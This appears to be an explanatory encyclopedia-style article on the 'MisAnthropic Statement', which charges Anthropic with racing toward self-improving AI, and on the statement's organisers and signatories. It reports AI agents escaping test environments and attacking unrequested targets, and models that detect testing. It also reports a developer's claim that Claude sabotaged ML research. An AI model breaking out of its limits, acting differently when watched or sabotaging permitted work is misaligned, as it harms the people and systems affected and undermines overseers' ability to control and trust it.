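# The MisAnthropic Statement: the November 2026 charge that Anthropic is not a safe AI company

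## Anthropic, its critics and the months before the share sale

The MisAnthropic Statement is a three-sentence public statement, dated 18 November 2026, whose signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised it and published it one day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic makes the Claude family of AI models. Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it is one of the few companies, usually called frontier laboratories, that build the most capable AI systems. The charge is a strange one to bring against Anthropic, because its founders started it in response to what they saw as a rival's carelessness about safety, and for most of its history the people most worried about AI were its allies.

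### The careful laboratory

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario is now chief executive and Daniela is president. Dario had been OpenAI's vice president of research and had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, early versions of the technology behind ChatGPT.

Amodei gave his own account of the departure in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). In 2019 and 2020, he and his future co-founders were studying what are now called scaling laws. Given more computing power and data, a fairly simple training method produces models that are better at cognitive tasks across the board. They saw this pattern in models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that it would hold for models costing billions. By his account, OpenAI's leadership mostly accepted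 this but disagreed with the group about its implications. Amodei thought that such an important technology had to be built properly, and that these models are hard to control because "we grow them more than we build them". He did not believe the leadership took this seriously, and the group left at the end of 2020.

He declined to go into detail, but several former employees told Nolan (2026), for the Fortune article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders also thought OpenAI's leaders were too untrustworthy to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played a role. In either account, the founders thought a frontier laboratory was badly run and responded by starting another, and much of the later argument about Anthropic is about that decision.

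Anthropic calls its strategy the "race to the top". The theory is that if a careful company succeeds commercially, its rivals will have to compete on safety too. When the Council's president, Mike Froman, pointed out that a cynic would call this marketing, Amodei gave three examples. He said Anthropic had paid for years of research into what happens inside AI models, when the work had no commercial value. It had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, partly to avoid starting a race. It had also been the first company to publish a "responsible scaling policy", which other companies imitated within months.

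Amodei chose these examples himself, so they are not a neutral sample. The delayed release is still decent evidence of sincerity, because it probably cost the company a great deal. The policy that rivals imitated bears more directly on the theory, because it is the only example in which they changed what they did.

Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in 2023 and has revised it several times. Under the policy, the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an unskilled person make a biological weapon, and requires stricter security and release conditions once a model has them. Amodei compared the policy's levels to the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens.

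Anthropic's staff matched its image. The company had a safety team before it had a product, Nolan reports, and most early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its members came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. Anthropic has since grown to more than 5,000 employees. As late as March 2025, Amodei said the company's promises had held up pretty well "so far, fingers crossed".

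### CAIS and its sentence of 2023

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), directed by Dan Hendrycks, describes its mission as reducing large-scale risks from AI through research, advocacy and building up the field. It became widely known on 30 May 2023, when it published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to its web page, the statement is short so that experts, who had found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, could do so and see how many others shared that concern.

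More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

Dario Amodei signed too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists him among the chief executives of top laboratories, with Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Daniela Amodei's name is also on the list. The organisation confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

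So in 2023 the organisers of the later statement and the company they would accuse had put their names to the same sentence. Signing it committed no one to a pause, a rule or a test of conduct, so a signatory could think AI might cause human extinction and go on building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay discussed below, Amodei writes that slowing down "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them for that purpose would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

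By early 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was criticising Anthropic in public. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* carried the line "Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment", referring to a change in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Relations were mixed, however. Later in the year, issue #75 discussed Anthropic's June call for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

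### Recursive self-improvement

Everything that happened next involved the idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do that work better still. In a made-up example, a company's engineers, with some help from their current model, need twelve months to build the next one. The new model is a better programmer and runs more of the experiments itself, so its successor takes six months, and the one after that takes three. People who check the models for dangerous behaviour have less time with each generation, so they can check less unless checking speeds up just as much.

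Whether RSI had begun by September 2026 depended partly on how strictly the term was used. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) described it as a hypothetical future AI able to improve its own capabilities automatically. Amodei used the term for something already under way. He wrote that same week that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. That can be true while people are still involved in the process, as long as the models do a growing share of the work.

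### The July disclosures

In July 2026 OpenAI and, about a week later, Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were working as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without constant human supervision. OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and tools. Anthropic reported three incidents of its own. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press).

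Anthropic had begun searching its records only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, although the earliest of its three incidents dated from April. Congressman Greg Casar raised the delay in a letter to Amodei on 2 September, writing that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar, 2026).

People inside the laboratories were uneasy as well. More than 1,300 employees signed a letter that July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, and Amodei signed it too, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky and he favoured voluntary steps and binding rules to slow it.

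### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Two days later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced on X that he had resigned. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model is trained on vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. They were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds human intelligence.

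He had a different complaint about each company. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff had internalized them but raced anyway, because they believed that no rival would be as responsible and that they therefore had the best chance of building superintelligence safely. Anthropic's founders had reasoned the same way in 2020, but he was a new recruit who no longer believed the argument.

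The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon thought the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake, and that he did not think private companies should be making such a decision alone. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he feared what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described models that can detect when they are being tested, which makes test results harder to trust, and a mood of "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped people justify pressing on.

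He had been at Anthropic for only four months and reported no breach of any rule, so his testimony is not proof of misconduct. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, though he kept his stake in OpenAI. Almost at once, two senior colleagues publicly backed his most startling claim, that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

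Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In a post reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on overseeing AI systems, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

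Hubinger's 10% estimate is one person's judgement about an event with no precedent, and other serious researchers give far lower figures. He also said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. His admission that there was no plan is harder to dismiss, because his job is to know the state of his field.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before and had attracted far less notice. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI.

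City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes the company's official answer, given by a spokesperson. Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", had always been open about the risks, and tested its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The spokesperson also pointed to the RSP. On the race, the spokesperson said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a "lawful, verifiable way to work together" to pace the release of powerful models. In saying so, Anthropic conceded a good part of Coxon's account of the problem and made the solution depend on other companies. Amodei seems to have taken much the same view, as Paddo quotes him as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

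### 12 September

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, the heads of the four biggest laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists their statements in Eastern time. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but there were still details to work through.

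Amodei said he had changed his mind about timing because of the speed-up from recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable, equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet". He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, now that the models were advanced enough to be worth studying.

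His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The easiest would ban plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, and the hardest would put a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

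Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Their presence alone would not slow development, but Amodei argued that no one can trust a promise to slow down without a means of checking it. The slowing would come from the second and third steps, which Anthropic could not take alone, and he wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models. He also set a limit on the slowdown, arguing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China.

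President Trump told reporters on the Sunday that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that would not happen, and that he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. David Sacks, a former Trump official and an influential voice in Silicon Valley, had replied late on Saturday night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture is when companies shape the rules on their industry to suit themselves.

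## What the statement says and who organised it

Sacks suspected that the laboratories' talk of danger was a pretext. The MisAnthropic Statement, which appeared two months later, starts from the opposite assumption. Its signatories use Anthropic's warnings against it, accusing the company of doing what it warns about.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* opens with the charge that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could put power in a few hands and "escape human control", yet the company itself "races to build it first". The signatories say the company relies on "safety branding" to win over investors, staff and the public, while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power", which they say it is making "in the name of the greater good".

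### Seven claims in three sentences

| Claim | What kind of claim it is | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic warns about self-improving AI | Fact | Its essays, policies and share prospectus |
| It races to build that AI first | Fact about conduct, and a reading of its aims | How much of its research its models do, how fast that share is growing, and what it tells investors about its lead |
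| It uses safety branding to court investors, employees and the public | Fact about its messages, and a reading of motive | Its recruitment and investor material, and what it has given up for safety |
| It has "quietly weakened" its pledges | Fact | The old and new policies side by side, and how it announced the changes |
| It has lobbied for self-serving regulation | Fact about lobbying, and a reading of motive | Draft bills, lobbying records, and who would gain from each provision |
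| It is not a safe AI company | Value judgment that rests on facts | Its safeguards, incidents and risk estimates, set against some standard of safety |
| Its attempt to amass power is reckless, and people must reject it | Reading of motive, and a value judgment | Its ownership, political spending and plans for any lead it gains; no evidence can settle the "must" |

Anthropic confirms the claim about its warnings. Nolan reports that the company told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The claim about racing is harder to confirm. Amodei says recursive self-improvement is starting to happen at Anthropic, so the company is at least building it. Whether Anthropic is trying to be first depends on its aims, which are hard to judge from outside because a company that only wanted to keep level with OpenAI might look much the same.

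Much of the accusation depends on the word "yet", which implies that warning about the technology and building it contradict each other. The two can be consistent if, as Coxon's colleagues believed, no rival would build it as responsibly. To establish hypocrisy, a critic has to show that this reasoning is bad or that Anthropic fails to follow it by cutting safety for speed. Coxon attacked the reasoning but reported no such cuts.

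The facts about Anthropic's branding are barely in dispute. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Daniela Amodei, speaking at Nasdaq a few hours before the shares began trading, said that Anthropic was unlike other technology companies, largely because of its "safety-first" culture. The race to the top depends on such appeals, since it works only if customers, recruits and investors reward care. A brand can also be accurate. The complaint therefore has force only if the signatories are right about the weakened pledges and the lobbying, which would show that the company no longer matched its brand.

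Some critics go further and say the warnings are a ploy to lift share prices or win favourable rules. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argued against this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a month before the statement appeared. He pointed out that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. He also argued that experts without a stake worry just as much, citing Grace and colleagues, who in 2024 surveyed 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

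Alexander's evidence is good reason to think Anthropic means what it says, but it does little to rebut the statement, whose signatories never accuse the company of faking its fears. Sincere fears can still attract staff and money, and racing looks more reckless, if anything, when a company believes its own warnings.

The claim that Anthropic quietly weakened its pledges has two parts, and one could be true without the other. Anyone can check whether Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy by comparing the old version with the new one. "Quietly" is doubtful if it means that Anthropic hid the change, because the press covered it, with criticism from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, and CAIS's own newsletter also reported it. The word may still be right if it means that Anthropic publicised loosening the policy less than it had publicised adopting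 it.

"Self-serving" is vaguer, because a company can serve itself by pressing for light rules or for heavy ones that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture was about heavy rules. The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October raised the worry about light ones. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. People who want strict rules and people who want hardly any can therefore both sign a sentence against "self-serving regulation" while objecting to different things.

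The fact that Anthropic would gain from a rule doesn't prove a selfish motive, since a good rule may happen to suit the company that proposes it. Stronger evidence of such a motive would be that Anthropic changed its position on a bill when its commercial interests changed. If it had supported a rule that cost it money, that would be evidence against one.

### "Not safe" and "less safe than its rivals"

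The signatories say that Anthropic is not safe, judging it against a standard rather than against OpenAI, Google DeepMind or other competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made the same distinction three weeks earlier in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thought Anthropic's safety culture was relatively strong but still inadequate.

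This is why the company's usual defence does not answer the charge. In September, a spokesperson told City AM only how Anthropic's safeguards ranked against the rest of the industry's, and that ranking could be accurate even if Anthropic was not safe.

Other critics do make the comparison. Steven Adler used to work on safety at OpenAI and is a co-founder of Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that writes safety benchmarks for the industry. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows believe Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". That is a far stronger accusation, and Adler was passing on other people's opinions. It is also ambiguous, because the company most likely to cause a catastrophe might be the most careless one or the one that reaches dangerous abilities soonest.

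The statement does not define "safe", and whether Anthropic qualifies depends on the definition. If a safe AI company must have a worked-out plan for keeping superintelligence under control, Hubinger's admission in September that Anthropic had no such plan nearly settles the question, and the other frontier laboratories very likely fail too. If a safe company is one whose present models are unlikely to do serious harm, the answer depends on test results and on incidents like the July break-outs. Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low.

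The statement also slips between two similar phrases. In the preamble, the organisers object that Anthropic presents itself as "an AI safety company", meaning one that works on safety. The signatories then deny that it is "a safe AI company". Anthropic could work on safety without being safe, just as a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses could leak one.

### Why Anthropic and not its rivals

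The preamble, which stands above the statement on its website, explains why the organisers single out Anthropic even if every frontier laboratory would fail the test. They grant that "Anthropic and its rivals are racing to build superintelligence" through recursive self-improvement, but they say Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation to advance its commercial and political ambitions. They therefore object to what the whole industry is building and to how Anthropic in particular presents itself.

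Holly Elmore's *Anthropic delenda est* uses the same reasoning with much less restraint. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and signed the statement. Her title adapts a Roman senator's call to destroy Carthage. People ask her why she attacks Anthropic when there are "more evil AI companies". She answers that it does the same harm as the rest by making superintelligence, and "its own unique harm" by spreading the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic makes it. She argues that nobody, including Anthropic, yet knows whether that is true. On this view, a good reputation is itself dangerous, because a public that trusts one developer has less reason to ask all of them to stop.

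"Uniquely" is probably too strong, because in 2023 VentureBeat called Elon Musk's new company, xAI, the fourth top research laboratory focused on an AI apocalypse. But Anthropic has pressed the claim for longer and more insistently than most, and Nolan says it has long positioned itself as the most responsible laboratory.

The signatories endorsed the three sentences that come after the preamble, which introduces them as "the following statement". The preamble's admission that Anthropic's rivals are also racing is therefore not part of what they signed. Most readers of news reports will see only the quoted statement, and they could easily think that racing is a fault particular to Anthropic.

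Neither part contains a specific policy demand. The only action the signatories call for is to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, and they do not say what that would involve. They do not ask Anthropic to pause, investors to withhold money or Congress to pass a law. The protesters who gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters the next day did make a specific demand, a ban on recursive self-improvement. The statement would have lost its accelerationist signatories, who want AI built as fast as possible, if it had made a demand like that. CAIS also left policy demands out of its 2023 sentence on extinction to keep a broader group of signatories.

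### The three charges in the announcement

The statement gives no dates or examples. Some appear in the press release that CAIS put out the same day, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out its three charges:

1. Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to stock-market investors as a core advantage.
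2. In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy by dropping its commitments to a unilateral pause, meaning a halt by Anthropic alone, whether or not its rivals also stopped.
3. It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

These three charges are easier to check than anything in the statement. A reader can check the company's offering documents for the pitch to investors, and can likewise check the pause commitments and the successive versions of the policy. CAIS also resolves the ambiguity about regulation, at least for itself, by objecting that Anthropic wanted lighter rules. All three charges, though, concern a gap between what Anthropic says and what it does. Proving them would show that the company is inconsistent or less committed than it was, but showing that it is "not safe" would take further argument.

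The word "reckless" also describes different things in the two documents. In the statement it describes an attempt to amass power. In the announcement CAIS applies it to an "attempt to build recursively self-improving AI and consolidate power", putting the technology first, as one would expect from an organisation whose best-known publication is about extinction from AI. The statement's wording suits a wider group, including people who worry about a powerful company but do not much fear AI itself.

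### Who organised it

CAIS described its role in two ways. In the announcement of 18 November, it said it had "joined a rare coalition of prominent figures" in signing, which suggests the coalition already existed. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in CAIS's newsletter (*AISN #86*) that CAIS had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories.

The newsletter's version fits the other evidence better. The press and general contact addresses on the statement's website both belong to CAIS. Constantin named CAIS as the organiser the day after publication, so its role was hardly a secret. The website names no author for the text, and Hendrycks comes last in its list of signatories, below dozens of professors and campaigners. Still, "joined" was an evasive word for CAIS to use while it was accusing Anthropic of managing its image.

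### Hendrycks's reasons and his ties to other companies

Hendrycks gave his reason in a comment that Constantin quotes. He said the members of the coalition disagree on almost everything, but they all see a threat in "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This complaint differs from the three charges. Hendrycks takes Anthropic to be sincere and sees its sincerity as the problem, because people who are sure of their good intentions find it easy to excuse their own power. Anthropic would struggle to answer this, since proof that it means well, such as its decision to hold back the first Claude, does not rebut him. For the same reason, it is hard to say what evidence could count against his view.

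In 2023 he became a safety adviser to xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, and in 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels the data that other companies use to train their models. He told Fortune (2024) that he held no equity and that Scale AI paid him "$12 a year instead of $1", the $1 being his salary at xAI. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor page for the Singapore Conference on AI, still listed him as xAI's safety adviser in April 2025. It is unclear whether he held either post in November 2026, and the list of signatories gives only his position at the Center for AI Safety. The center also recruited its president, Devin Kim, from xAI, where Kim had been an early employee.

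A salary of a dollar a year and no shares make money an unlikely motive. Loyalty and personal ties are harder to rule out. They matter mostly to the choice of Anthropic as the target, since Musk's company, xAI, is a competitor and no comparable statement names it. The preamble gives a reason for that choice that is unrelated to xAI. CAIS has also had connections on Anthropic's side. VentureBeat reported that CAIS received more than 90% of its funding in 2023 through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker run by a couple prominent in effective altruism, the movement many of Anthropic's early staff came from.

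No prominent critic appears to have made an issue of Hendrycks's advisory work. In the reply Nolan quotes, Anthropic's spokesperson defended the race to the top and did not mention its critics' interests. The charges about investors, pledges and lobbying rest on documents that anyone can check without trusting Hendrycks.

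## Who signed, and why opposed camps signed together

*The MisAnthropic Statement* had 92 signatories when it was published on 18 November. The table counts each person once, under a single field, which takes some judgement. For example, Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, but the table lists him as a campaigner because he founded and chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a ban on superintelligence.

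| Field | Number | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners and heads of nonprofits | 26 | Nate Soares, Max Tegmark, Tristan Harris, Holly Elmore, Connor Leahy, Bill McKibben, Dan Hendrycks |
| AI researchers, other computer scientists and cognitive scientists | 14 | Judea Pearl, Thomas Dietterich, Geoffrey Irving, Gary Marcus, Douglas Hofstadter |
| Mathematicians and statisticians | 13 | Peter Scholze, James Maynard, David Mumford |
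| Scholars in other fields | 10 | Steven Pinker, Oliver Hart, Sheldon Glashow, George Church |
| Company founders and investors | 9 | Thomas Wolf, Igor Babuschkin, Guillaume Verdon, George Hotz, Rumman Chowdhury |
| Philosophers | 7 | Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton, Thomas Metzinger |
| Writers and their representatives | 7 | Rutger Bregman, Joanne Harris, Émile P. Torres, Mary Rasenberger |
| Law professors | 4 | Laurence Tribe, Lawrence Lessig, Katharina Pistor, Christopher Kutz |
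| Politicians and political consultants | 2 | Baburam Bhattarai, Robert Creamer |

Six signatories have won a Nobel Prize, a Turing Award or a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Constantin's article had "Nobel and Turing winners" in its headline, but only Judea Pearl won for work on AI. Glashow won his Nobel for particle physics, and Hart won his for the theory of contracts, including who should control a company when contracts can't cover every situation. Hart's expertise is therefore relevant to Anthropic's ownership.

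A little under half of the 92 signatories work on AI, counting those who campaign against it or sell products built on it. About 20 have done technical AI research.

The organisers seem to have recruited partly through personal networks. Ten signatories list a connection to Harvard and six list one to Berkeley, including four Berkeley professors of philosophy or law. Three work for the Future of Life Institute and three more lead PauseAI organisations. Others are harder to link to a network, such as Bhattarai, a former prime minister of Nepal who gives his affiliation as the Society of Nepalese Architects.

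The list grew quickly. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, and Hiscott and Hendrycks put the total at more than 1,000 on 24 November. Anyone can sign on the website by giving a name and an email address, and title and affiliation are optional. Signers must then confirm by email, which shows that they control the address but not who they are or whether they hold the post they claim. The later total therefore measures public support, and whatever authority the statement has comes from the names on the launch-day list.

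### How one text could suit them all

Constantin sorts the signatories into AI safety researchers, open-source advocates, AI ethicists and accelerationists, and writes that they "rarely agree on anything about AI". Leahy, who runs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, publicly debated two other signatories on the dangers of advanced AI, Hotz in 2023 and Verdon in 2024.

The statement's first sentence made it easier for opposed camps to sign together. In it, the signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, but they never make that claim themselves. Someone who thinks the warning is nonsense can still agree that Anthropic gives it and then acts as if it were false.

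Pinker, whose name came first on the list, has been such a sceptic. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for two decades, and in 2025 he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two men hold nearly opposite views on AI, and neither had to change his mind to sign.

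The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". People agree on a conclusion and leave out their reasons, as judges on the same court often do. This is a respectable way to reach a decision, but it makes the signatures harder to count as evidence, because "not a safe AI company" can mean that Anthropic might cause human extinction, that its chatbot helps fraudsters, or that nobody can hold it to account. Ninety-two people agreeing on one of these claims would be stronger evidence for it than 92 people divided among all three.

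### What each camp has against Anthropic

The safety and pause advocates object to the technology itself. The day after the statement, Soares argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that the company does not behave sensibly even by its leaders' own view of the danger. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. Elmore wants to halt AI development altogether.

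Verdon's signature is the most surprising. He founded the accelerationist movement, often shortened to e/acc, under the pseudonym "Beff Jezos", and its members can hardly object to racing as such. But many of them fear that a few companies or governments will control AI, and they see having many competing developers as the best protection. To them, a company that talks about danger, asks for rules and keeps its models closed looks like the problem.

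Open-source developers often share this worry but not the enthusiasm for speed. They want people to be able to download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run or alter the model on their own machines. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. Wolf's company, Hugging Face, is the main host of models with public weights, and Hotz's company, tiny corp, makes software and computers for running AI outside the big data centres.

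A dispute the week after the statement shows why such people might distrust Anthropic. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude of trying to "sabotage" machine-learning research "at every stage". Schirano, who was not among the 92, was so annoyed that he built a tool to send such work to other companies' models. Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company does not degrade Claude's answers about AI research when people use it. But he added that Anthropic had limited some of its Fable 5.2 model's AI research skills during training, "like kernel work". Kernels are the low-level programs that make chips run AI models quickly.

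Schirano's accusation goes further than anything Anthropic admitted, but even the admission would divide the signatories. Anyone who fears recursive self-improvement should welcome an AI that is worse at building AI, at least if Anthropic's own researchers accept the same limit. An open-source developer would see a company that uses its own models to speed up its research while selling everyone else a model with some of those skills held back. Hotz has a direct stake in this, because writing efficient kernels is a large part of what tiny corp's software does.

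Critics who focus on present-day harms have a different complaint. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who was not among the 92 either, says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has paid too much attention to possible future catastrophes and too little to the harm that current AI can do, including ordinary chatbot errors. People have already used Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to write malware, and recently to steal data from the Mexican government.

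Chowdhury comes from this tradition. She used to run Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning, and now heads Humane Intelligence, which organises public tests of AI models. She has criticised what she calls "moral outsourcing", the habit of talking about AI as though it acted by itself, which lets the people who built it avoid blame. Talk of an AI that "escapes human control" is an obvious example.

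Torres goes further and attacks the movement that produced most of the safety advocates. Torres signed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist". TESCREAL is an acronym that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined for a group of related ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. They argue that these ideologies led people to try to build all-purpose superhuman AI, and that people who fear such AI and people who long for it share intellectual roots. By that account, the statement's organisers, some of its endorsers and Anthropic's founders belong to three branches of the same tradition.

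Legal scholars can object to Anthropic without any theory of AI, since they would have reason to worry about a very powerful private company even if its models never misbehaved. Tribe is one of America's leading constitutional lawyers. Pistor's *The Code of Capital* describes how private lawyers use the law to turn assets into lasting wealth. Lessig has studied how money corrupts institutions, and in 2024 he gave free legal help to current and former OpenAI employees who wanted the right to warn the public about their company's technology. People with these interests are likely to care most about the statement's final sentence, on amassing power "in the name of the greater good".

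### Remedies that work against each other

The camps all object to concentrated power, but some want nobody to have that power and others want it spread as widely as possible.

If Congress banned recursive self-improvement, Soares and Elmore would have much of what they want, while Verdon would have lost almost everything he has campaigned for. Enforcing the ban would require inspectors to check what AI companies are doing with their computers, and an open-source developer might see those inspectors as a greater threat to freedom than Anthropic is.

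Suppose Anthropic gave up its control over Claude by publishing the weights. That would largely answer the open-source complaint, because thousands of companies and universities could run the model without Anthropic's permission. The safety advocates would be appalled, because Anthropic could no longer change or withdraw the model as it can on its own servers. Thousands of people would have copies, and users could train away the safeguards. Critics of present-day harms might also be unhappy, since a fraudster could run Claude with no company watching.

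Independent audits and licences would suit the lawyers and probably Chowdhury, who argued in 2023 for a global body to oversee AI. But Hiscott and Hendrycks put Anthropic's share-sale valuation at $1.5 trillion, so the company can easily afford audits that a small open-source project often can't. The same law can therefore look like overdue accountability to one signatory and protection for Anthropic to another, which is why both can condemn "self-serving regulation".

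Torres's remedy does not fit well with any of these. In a 2024 paper, Torres and Gebru urged researchers to stop pursuing all-purpose AI and instead build systems for well-defined tasks, which engineers know how to test. In practice, that comes close to the safety advocates' ban, although Torres rejects much of their reasoning.

A boycott might be the easiest remedy for the camps to agree on, because it needs no law and no shared view of what should replace Anthropic. The computer scientist Cal Newport reports that Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, has called for a boycott of consumer products from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The statement names only Anthropic, and people who gave up Claude alone would probably switch to ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. That would move money from Anthropic to competitors that the organisers themselves say are also racing to build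 superintelligence.

The coalition is therefore much better suited to damaging Anthropic's reputation than to changing the law. If some members took a bill to Congress, others would probably oppose it.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

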